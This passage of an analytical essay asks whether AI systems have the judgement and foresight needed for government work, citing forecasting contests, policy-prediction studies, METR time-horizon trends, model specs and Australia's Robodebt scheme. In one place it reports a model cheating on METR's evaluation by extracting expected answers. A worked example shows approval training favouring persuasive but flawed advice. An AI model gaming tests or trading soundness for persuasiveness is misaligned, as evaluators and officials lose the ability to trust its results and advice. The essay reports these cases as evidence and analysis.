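ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026 its organisers announced that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, a result reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no system had done before. By November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's staff, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary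 forecasting questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but its criticisms are specific. One is that the human forecasts in ForecastBench date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute itself says that extrapolating from those forecasts becomes less reliable over time. But the Metaculus contests also ended close to a tie, and their professionals forecast at the same time as the bots and could talk to each other. Good Judgment cited earlier Metaculus contests that the professionals had won easily, but the 2026 results supersede those.

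Good Judgment's other main criticism is that AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In its explanations, the system listed market trackers among its main sources. Such copying would matter a great deal in government, because there is no market price for what a new benefits rule will do to rent arrears.

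Models forecast much less accurately when they can't look anything up. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or background information. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On questions settled after the cutoff date that the researchers chose, always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored 0.216. Four Claude models did modestly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Claude Opus 4.6, the newer of the two models from the more expensive Opus line, scored worst of the four. These models are no longer current and real forecasters look things up, so the test is weak evidence of how well the best systems forecast. But it suggests that contest results depend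 heavily on fresh information, and less of that is available about a policy nobody has tried.

Some contest questions concern institutions. One in the spring was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic gives a large American firm likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. These are forecasts of what a government will do, whereas an official drafting a rule needs to know what everyone else will do once her government has acted.

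### Asking what would happen if

A conditional forecast comes closer to that. It estimates the probability of one event if another happens, such as whether crime will rise if a city cuts its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten, and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions. The institute's staff expect gradual improvement, think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at this, and are working on a new test.

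Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead an official about what her decision will cause. Suppose a benefits office tightens its checks in 80% of the years when fraud has been rising and in 20% of the years when it has been steady, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. The share of fraudulent claims in the following year is:

| | Office tightens checks | Office leaves checks alone |
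|---|---|---|
| Fraud had been rising | 3% | 4% |
| Fraud had been steady | 1% | 2% |

Tighter checks lower fraud by one percentage point in both high-fraud and low-fraud years. But the office mostly tightens its checks in high-fraud years, so average fraud is 2.6% when it tightens them (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) and 2.4% when it doesn't (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2). A forecaster can therefore be right to predict more fraud if the office tightens its checks, but that forecast doesn't help the office decide whether to tighten them.

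The remedy in this example is to forecast each row separately. AI systems could do the same with many more variables, since they can make a thousand forecasts with little effort. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Someone also has to think of the right variables. An office that had never recorded whether fraud was rising, for example, couldn't separate the rows.

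The institute plans to study causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can observe the effects of a decision directly. The results should show whether models can tell causes from correlations, but they will be weaker evidence about government, where people who dislike the effects of a rule can campaign to change it.

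Randomised experiments also measure effects, because chance decides who receives the treatment. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research showing that models can sometimes predict treatment effects better than human forecasters. This is better evidence of institutional foresight than forecasts of car deliveries, because the models are predicting effects.

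How much a model's accuracy at predicting experiments tells us about its ability to predict policy depends on the kind of experiment. In a survey experiment, someone reads a message and answers questions about it a few minutes later. A field trial follows what people do in ordinary life, where they can forget the message, ask a neighbour about it or find a lawyer. A national policy also affects the people who run the system. If an office tries a stricter form on 500 claimants, its caseworkers can absorb the extra queries. With 100,000 claimants, the main effect may be a longer queue, which a model could fail to predict even if it predicted every survey experiment correctly.

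### Policies whose effects are already known

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested models on 40 past policies, from minimum-wage increases to gun laws, whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. In one of the best-known cases, Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose because parents came to see the fine as a price for extra time. This finding might be relevant to a government that fines claimants for late forms.

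He put each case to four models with five different prompts, ten times each, which makes 8,000 trials. The models answered 79.6% correctly, but they differed widely:

| Model | All 40 cases | The 26 cases that asked for a direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 51.7% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to how well the models predict effects. It covers the 26 cases in which they chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and they averaged 69.3%. In the other 14 cases they only had to accept or reject a stated effect, and the right answer was always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have got 100% of those trials right. The models got 98.7%.

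The prompt mattered about as much as the model. On the 26 direction cases, accuracy was 72% with a plain question and 93.1% when He asked the model to think step by step. It fell to 53.3% when He told the model it was an experienced econometrician, and to 34.2%, about what guessing would achieve, when He mentioned that some analysts thought the policy had made no meaningful difference. Ministers often have a view about their policies before they ask for advice. If they put that view in the question, a model may repeat it despite having learned what the research found.

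The main finding is that step-by-step reasoning helped about half as much when a policy's effect was counter-intuitive (a gain of 13.8 percentage points) as when it was obvious (26.7 points). He concludes that a model's first intuition anchors the reasoning that follows. But accuracy across all prompts was about the same on counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on obvious ones (68.2%), which is strange if intuition was the main obstacle.

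The wording of the questions may explain part of the pattern. He asked what would have happened if the policy had *not* been introduced. California's tobacco programme reduced smoking, so the right answer there is that smoking would have increased, and a model that overlooks the "not" gets it wrong. Step-by-step reasoning would help catch that mistake. In the daycare case, fines increased lateness, so the right answer is that lateness would have decreased. A model that wrongly assumes fines reduce lateness, and also overlooks the "not", gives the right answer by accident. If such double mistakes were common, they would raise the plain-question score on counter-intuitive cases and leave less room for reasoning to improve it. He could check this by asking directly what each policy did. More cases would also help, since only eight of the 26 were counter-intuitive.

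The models' training data probably covered these policies, because He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in it. He argues that the models weren't simply reproducing results from that data, since they did no better on more heavily cited studies and got the much-cited daycare case right only 39% of the time. That is some evidence, but all 40 studies are well known, so citation counts may have had little bearing on whether a study was in the training data.

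The test therefore measures how well a model applies published research, which is useful but different from foresight. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine also answered all 40 cases and scored between 63% and 65%, below every model. An official without time to read the literature could learn a lot from GPT-5.2 about policies like those economists have studied, but she would still have to decide whether her own policy was like them.

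### Rule changes on a social network

A study of Weibo, a Chinese social network, comes closest to testing institutional foresight. Weibo lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and its staff decide which corrections to display. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) identified five changes made to the system's rules between 2023 and 2025. One widened the group of users who could submit corrections, and another introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for each eligible correction that Weibo approved.

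The researchers gave four models the text of each new rule and up to 90 days of earlier data. The models had to predict whether four things would go up, go down or stay about the same: the number of corrections submitted, the number of people submitting them, the number displayed, and how much attention they drew. They made each prediction for days 1 to 14 and for days 29 to 90, which made 40 questions across five rule changes. To determine the right answers, the researchers projected the earlier data forwards with a statistical model, compared the actual results with that projection, and counted anything within 20% of it as unchanged.

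GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% of the questions right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.3%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 51.7% and Qwen3.6 39.2%. Twelve people who knew Weibo's correction system answered the same questions from the same materials and averaged 50.0%. GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well on the later period (63.3%) as on the first two weeks (70.0%). Someone who answered "up" to every question would have scored 40%, slightly more than Qwen3.6.

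The payment rule shows why such predictions are hard. Submissions, contributors and displayed corrections all rose and stayed up. Attention per correction roughly matched the projection for the first two weeks but had fallen below it by the second period. An official who forecast only the number of corrections would have called the rule a success.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over the human forecasters is less solid than 40 questions would suggest, because the outcomes of one rule change tend to move together:

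| Rule change | Up | Unchanged | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users may submit (November 2023) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval feedback and more exposure (December 2023) | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| New descriptions of the rules (April 2024) | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Payment (May 2025) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Replies by companies (October 2025) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The study asked eight questions about each of five rule changes. A forecaster who gave the same answer to all eight questions about a rule change, choosing whichever answer was most often correct, would have got 28 of the 40 right (70%), more than GPT-6 Astra did. The study is therefore closer to a test with five questions than to one with 40. GPT-6 Astra led by fewer than seven questions, and a better understanding of one or two rule changes could explain that lead.

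The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The 50.0% is an average of individuals, and panels that combine their forecasts usually do better, as both Metaculus teams did. All five rule changes were at least about a year old, so the newest models may have read about their effects, and the human forecasters may have remembered them. Other things were happening on Weibo at the same time, so the rule changes may not have caused the outcomes counted as "right" answers. The result still counts against the claim that models have no institutional foresight. GPT-6 Astra probably knew something about how people respond to rules, and on this evidence it wasn't worse than people who knew the system.

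Fan and colleagues also tried to predict daily activity with a simulation in which groups of imaginary contributors joined, submitted corrections or stopped taking part. The language models proposed how a new rule would change this behaviour, and the researchers adjusted the proposals to fit the first 10 or 30 days of real data. The simulation then forecast the next 20 or 60 days. Average correlations with real daily activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

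That is a poor result, but it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the models. The simulation produced smooth curves while real activity fluctuated, and a simple trend line might have done just as badly. The researchers compared the simulation only with other model-guided versions. Many policy decisions don't depend on daily peaks, but a manager deciding how many reviewers to schedule on a particular day does need to predict them, and shouldn't rely on this method.

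In another of the study's tests, models had to predict how much attention each correction would get. Attention had almost nothing to do with a correction's quality (a correlation of −0.006), but GPT-6 Astra predicted more attention for better corrections (an implied correlation of 0.32). A much smaller language model, which the researchers had trained on 20,000 records from Weibo, sorted corrections into three levels of attention with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the best general model and 31.9% for GPT-6 Astra. This modestly supports Hayek's view that local knowledge matters, though here a machine could learn that knowledge from records. An office that keeps good records of how claimants respond to its letters may get better predictions from a small model trained on them than from a more capable general model.

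Simulations can also run without any check against what happened. Barnett and colleagues had a language model write short stories about harms from AI, such as political manipulation, and then rewrite each story as if a government had adopted certain policies. A second model, adjusted to match the ratings of ordinary people, scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed in both versions. A search program looked for the best combinations among more than two billion, using

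overall score = *α* × harm reduction − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support

Barnett and colleagues let policymakers choose the three weights, which makes a value judgement visible. They state that their scores measure perceived harm reduction and that the method is for early planning. If labels on AI-generated news don't stop manipulation but the model rewrites the story as if they do, labels will still score well. A ministry could easily mistake the output for a forecast because it includes numbers.

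### What foresight practitioners use AI for

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 people in 55 countries whose job is to help governments and companies think about the future. Two-thirds used AI somewhere in their work, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*. Most used it for early research, such as summarising documents and scanning for new trends. Far fewer built it into the whole process.

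Among respondents, 39% named saving time as a benefit and only 7% named better quality or wider scope. Their worries included shallow or derivative output, a bias towards English-language and Western sources, and the gradual loss of their own skills. Public-sector teams were especially cautious because of confidential data. Almost all respondents agreed that AI supplements human insight without replacing it.

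The survey is good evidence of how people used AI in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what AI can do. The respondents were judging systems from a period when the best bots still lost to professionals by 20 points per question, and few people in any profession would report that a machine could replace them. Their complaint about shallow output still matters because forecasting contests can't detect that fault. Contests supply the questions, whereas a practitioner has to notice that a window tax might affect health before anyone can estimate the probability. The Straits Times quotes Mantic's co-founder as saying that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions about the future, but none of the tests described here scored them on whether they asked the right ones.

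### Effects over years, in courts and in politics

All of these tests cover short periods, while a pension reform may take 20 years to show its main effects. Questions in the spring Metaculus contest had answers within about five months, and the Weibo study stopped at day 90. Researchers prefer questions they can score soon, and Astral Codex Ten could point to only one study of forecasts over 25 years, which tested people rather than AI. One proposed solution is to train a model only on old texts and ask it to predict events that have since happened. That would help, but the model might be much weaker than current ones because there is less old text to learn from.

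Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to predicting what policies do, because it relies on the world changing slowly. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which is sensible for most events but works less well where change is fast. In the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 2026, and it solved one within months. One miss is weak evidence, but Astral Codex Ten reports that such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A government that replaces caseworkers with AI agents is also moving away from the status quo, so forecasts of the effects may be less reliable too.

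In the tests here, no model read a draft rule and predicted whether a court would strike it down, on what grounds, and what the ministry would do next. Weibo's users could stop submitting corrections, but they couldn't challenge the new rule in a constitutional court or vote out the people who wrote it. Forecasting contests do include legal and political questions, but the forecasts concern whether an event will happen. That is also true of *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, which sets forecasts by experts and by three AI companies side by side, with the companies' reasons.

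Researchers could build part of such a test from old cases. They could give a model the draft of a law and the documents available at the time, ask it to predict the law's consequences, and compare its answers with later court judgments and audits. They would need obscure cases or models trained before the outcome, since otherwise the model might remember what happened. They would also need officials to do the same exercise, because nobody knows how often the civil servants who drafted those laws foresaw the judgments. The test would still miss some consequences. If honest claimants quietly stop applying, for example, there may be no judgment, audit or statistic to compare with the forecast.

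## The expectation that more capable systems will close the gap

Test results for AI models go out of date within months, so optimists rely more on how fast scores are rising than on any single score. They expect the remaining weaknesses in moral judgement and institutional foresight to disappear as models improve, just as many earlier weaknesses did. If they are right, a government that bases a ten-year plan on what models can't do in 2026 is making a mistake.

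### The argument from trends

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of the trend, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, where length is the time skilled people need. A task that takes people ten hours counts as ten hours even if a model finishes it in five minutes. To estimate the horizon, the researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often each model completed them. They then fitted a curve giving each model's chance of success at each task length.

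*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that growth continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, in about 22 months.

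Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

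Optimists can also point to a long record of AI gaining abilities that critics once thought out of reach. Hubert Dreyfus, who was scornful of chess programs in 1965, lost to one in 1967. More recently, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. In forecasting, the example closest to government, the best bots lost badly to professionals but almost matched them about a year later.

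This record is a good reason to distrust claims that machines will never do a particular task. It is less useful for predicting when they will, and it is selective, because people remember the predictions that failed. In chess, proofs and forecasts, everyone can also see sooner or later who was right, which is not true of many government decisions.

### What developers already leave to models

Developers already rely on their models' judgement. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned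 earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. OpenAI also wants models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec reserves larger choices for people. A passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. It must also support human oversight and accept correction and shutdown.

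In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics. But intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values, so the company thinks people still need a public document they can dispute and revise.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's character than OpenAI's rules of action do. It lists a few absolute prohibitions, but otherwise mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and asks Claude to use judgement. But it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if Claude's own ethical reasoning seems to favour it. thezvi thinks the contrast with OpenAI's approach has, if anything, widened. For a government, it matters more that neither company wants its model to impose the model's own view of what society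 should aim for.

These documents show that developers trust models to fill gaps, but they are weaker evidence that the models do it well. Developers profit when customers can give short instructions and leave the rest to the model. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the Spec.

In government, it is also hard to separate filling gaps from setting goals. If a ministry tells a model to reduce fraud "without undue hardship", the model has to decide how much hardship is undue, which is the value judgement implicit in the fraud threshold. The October revision also allowed users to explicitly override the principle of controlling side effects. thezvi regrets this, although when he consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the change made little practical difference. A ministry in a hurry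 could use the override to switch off the caution that institutional foresight requires.

### From software to government

A 50% success rate would be a scandal in a benefits office. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the general point about METR's measure: Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success tells us nothing about reliability. A simple version of METR's curve shows how much the required success rate matters:

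chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. Then *k* is about 0.86, and the curve gives these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
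| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on the exact shape of the curve where failures are rare. But the formula also supports the optimists' case. If *h* grows tenfold in a year and *k* stays the same, every limit grows tenfold, so the eight-minute limit becomes about 80 minutes. Low reliability would then only delay the use of models for long tasks by a year or two.

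The more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to government work at all. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones. Automatic scoring reduced the need for value judgements, no task involved other agents, and very few penalised mistakes. An official who drafts a benefits rule has to make value judgements, deal with claimants and courts who react to her, and live with mistakes she can't undo. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but these mostly concern programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much in other work.

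Results from real work are lower than METR's figures but are also rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Completion rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

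In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that the famous graphs are badly misleading. They do seem to overstate what models can do at work. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on work tasks of roughly three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. At METR's growth rate, agents would reach 27 hours on real work in about 11 months, provided that their performance there improves just as fast. Naam argues that it doesn't. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen, but a few months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend.

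METR has also begun to test judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models also designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at this, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This kind of judgement is therefore improving, though nobody can yet say how fast.

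The speed of progress is hard to measure, partly because ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that an extra point on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement, unlike an extra degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of heat. A model whose moral reasoning score rises from 60 to 80 may have closed half the gap between its judgement and a good magistrate's, or hardly any of it.

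### Learning without an answer key

AI has improved quickly at programming because a model can try a solution, run a test and learn from the result within minutes. At one test a minute, a single computer running continuously would produce more than a million results in two years. A benefits office that changes a rule may need the same two years to learn what happened to rent arrears, and it then has one result, which a recession or a rise in rents may have distorted. A simulation would be faster, but the model would learn whatever the simulation's designers believed about claimants.

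Value questions are harder still. No later event reveals the answer, and human approval, the usual substitute, can reward persuasiveness instead of judgement.

Suppose a model can write either sound policy advice that admits its uncertainty or flawed advice that reads better. Raters notice the flaw 20% of the time, and then they always prefer the sound advice. When they miss it, they prefer the flawed advice 70% of the time. Overall, they choose the flawed advice in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of comparisons.

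The scoring model learns to predict these choices. Under the usual formula, it scores the flawed advice ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points, higher. Training then moves the main model towards whatever scores higher. If the model began by writing each kind of advice half the time, and the penalty for moving away from that starting point has a strength of 0.1, it ends up writing flawed advice 92% of the time, although raters preferred that advice only 56% of the time.

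| How often raters notice the flaw | How often they prefer the flawed advice | Share of flawed advice after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 92% |
| 30% | 49% | 40% |
| 50% | 35% | 0.2% |

Nobody in this example wants to deceive anyone. The same training ruins the advice when raters are careless and makes it almost perfect when they notice half of the flaws. But raters may notice fewer flaws as models improve, because a model that writes better can make a weak argument look stronger. The advice could then get worse, moving from the bottom row of the table to the top row, while approval kept rising.

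Developers can counter this by hiring experts, giving raters more time or having a second model point out flaws. These measures should work well for errors of fact and arithmetic, but they will work less well for moral arguments as long as models grade those worse than people do. Raters also can't check in advance whether a policy will fail in 2035.

Automatic checks have a similar weakness. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes METR's attempt in June to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model tried to cheat, for example by extracting the expected answers. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The evaluators could at least see that the model had cheated, whereas a rater who finds a flawed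 argument convincing has no such warning.

### The cases that go wrong

A system's average score can rise a long way before the system is fit to decide alone, because correct decisions about other people don't help a claimant whose pension it stops by mistake. For example, a system might decide 97% of claims correctly on one try, but only 86% correctly every time when the pension office repeats the run and rewords the claimants' letters.

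At those rates, an office with 100,000 claims would make about 3,000 wrong decisions on a single pass, and about 14,000 claimants might get a wrong decision if they worded a letter differently or the system ran again. Independent errors alone could produce such a drop, since five independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

If a model always failed on the same 3% of claims, the office could learn to recognise them and give them to caseworkers. If the errors are scattered like this and could fall almost anywhere, the office can't identify those claims in advance, but it can run each file several times and refer any with conflicting answers to a person. That would catch errors that come and go, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

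Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, and failures of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The exam's figures therefore aren't error rates for benefit claims. A model may do better than this when it reads typed letters, though perhaps not when it reads scanned forms.

### Moral learning and moral inquiry

People also learn values without an answer key, which gives optimists a good reply to the argument about feedback. Children learn largely from approval, and some learn to please adults rather than to be fair. Yet many become decent judges of what they owe others, so moral learning is possible without checkable answers.

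People get feedback that a rater comparing two answers doesn't provide. A child who cheats at a game has to face the same friends the next day, and eventually someone cheats her. Developers could reproduce some of this feedback by asking raters to reassess advice after six months, or by training on complaints from the people the advice affected. This feedback would be better but much slower, so models' moral judgement might improve more slowly than their programming.

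Another reply is that moral skill may come with general reasoning. Noticing that two claimants are in the same position, or that an excuse would also cover an outrageous case, takes the same abilities as finding a mistake in a proof. The evidence is mixed. In *MoReBench*, moral reasoning scores were barely correlated with mathematics scores, but Lazar's team found that better-trained models had much more coherent preferences. Coherence is also only part of good judgement, since an official who always puts savings before claimants' hardship is coherent but can still judge their cases badly.

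The most ambitious hope is that models will improve moral inquiry itself. A model could search thousands of old decisions for cases where an office treated similar claimants differently, or write the best objection to a proposed threshold. Officials would only have to recognise a good objection, which is often easier than thinking of one.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, described philosophy as a slow but general way of solving problems, which people use when they have no faster method. If he is right, moral philosophy is hard to automate for the same reason that it is useful: nobody has a procedure for telling when it has succeeded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about using AI to make AI safe in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks conceptual work is harder to evaluate than experimental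 work, and so harder to hand over safely.

In *Are Frontier Reasoning Models useful on hard-to-verify problems?*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Dagon (2026) asked whether anyone had seen breakthroughs in philosophy like those in mathematics. Dagon had found the models helpful but not groundbreaking. One user's impression is weak evidence that AI can't make such breakthroughs, and so is the general lack of acclaimed philosophy by AI. Mathematicians accept a proof once they have checked it, but philosophers could argue about a correct moral theory for decades without agreeing on it.

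### Observations that would decide between the two sides

A ministry could test whether newer models show better judgement or are only more persuasive. It would collect 200 pieces of advice from each new generation of models and ask officials to rate them on a first reading. It would then pay experts to spend several days looking for flaws in each piece, without telling them which model wrote it. If first impressions improved while the number of serious flaws stayed the same or grew, the sceptics would be right about approval training. If the flaws became rarer at about the same rate as programming errors, that would be strong evidence that general progress carries over to judgement.

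The share of cases that a model gets right every time, across rewordings and repeated runs, is the key measure of reliability. For the optimists to be right, it must rise at least as quickly as the average score. Their view would also be much stronger if models became better than people at grading philosophical arguments and that lead held up under months of scrutiny by critics. Another year in which time horizons grew tenfold but models got no better at grading such arguments would be strong evidence against the optimists.

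Evidence about long-term foresight will take much longer to arrive. If researchers sealed a model's predictions about new reforms today, they would have to wait five or ten years to score them. By then the model would be long obsolete, and its developer could reasonably say that the newest one was better.

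## What inquiries and courts found when governments relied on automated decisions

Some automated government decisions are old enough that inquiries and courts have examined the results. Opponents of delegation often cite these cases. Two former officials, for example, used Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal to argue against the UAE's plan for AI agents. The official records show who knew what and when, which no controlled test can do. But the machines had little in common, and only one was a language model. To learn anything about AI from these cases, we have to separate what the machine did from what people decided.

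### Australia's Robodebt scheme

In 2015 the Australian government began trying to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services had developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure. It became known as Robodebt, the name its critics gave it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023.

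Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme's central mistake was to divide that total by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. She has no income while she is out of work, so she correctly receives A$600. But averaging spreads her wages over the whole year, as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175. The government therefore concludes that it overpaid her by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

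Two other people with the same yearly earnings and the same benefit payments would get the same bill:

| Earnings while receiving benefits | True debt | Debt according to averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she had lost her job | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight, which she hid | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| A$2,000 a fortnight, which she hid | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

Only payslips or bank statements could distinguish these people, and the government left them to produce these records. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from five years earlier, the government used the averaged figure. That default was in effect a value judgement that charging an honest person who couldn't prove her case was better than losing money to a dishonest one. Ministers and officials made that judgement, perhaps without noticing, and the software applied it.

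Peter Whiteford, who analysed income averaging for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed people earned a stable income throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He also found the method inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. The assumption was least accurate for the people the scheme targeted, since many people claim benefits because their income has changed.

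The commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. Its report called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

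Many people could have foreseen the harm, and some did. Officials set aside concerns about the scheme's legality before the Cabinet adopted it. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department accepted its losses instead of appealing, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

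The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the projected savings unrealistic. The costs of running the scheme, trying to repair it, holding inquiries and compensating people also offset any savings.

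Automation mainly increased the scale of the scheme. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission said automation was a key factor in the harm by "removing the human element". A caseworker who saw that a claimant had lost her job in January might have questioned spreading her wages over the whole year. The system also could not adapt, because its coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of it as "extremely rigid".

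Robodebt used a simple formula that was not learned from data and involved no weighing of reasons. Neither side of the debate about AI considers dividing by 26 to be judgement. The scheme's failure is strong evidence about what a government can do with a bad rule, but it is not evidence about whether a language model can judge.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

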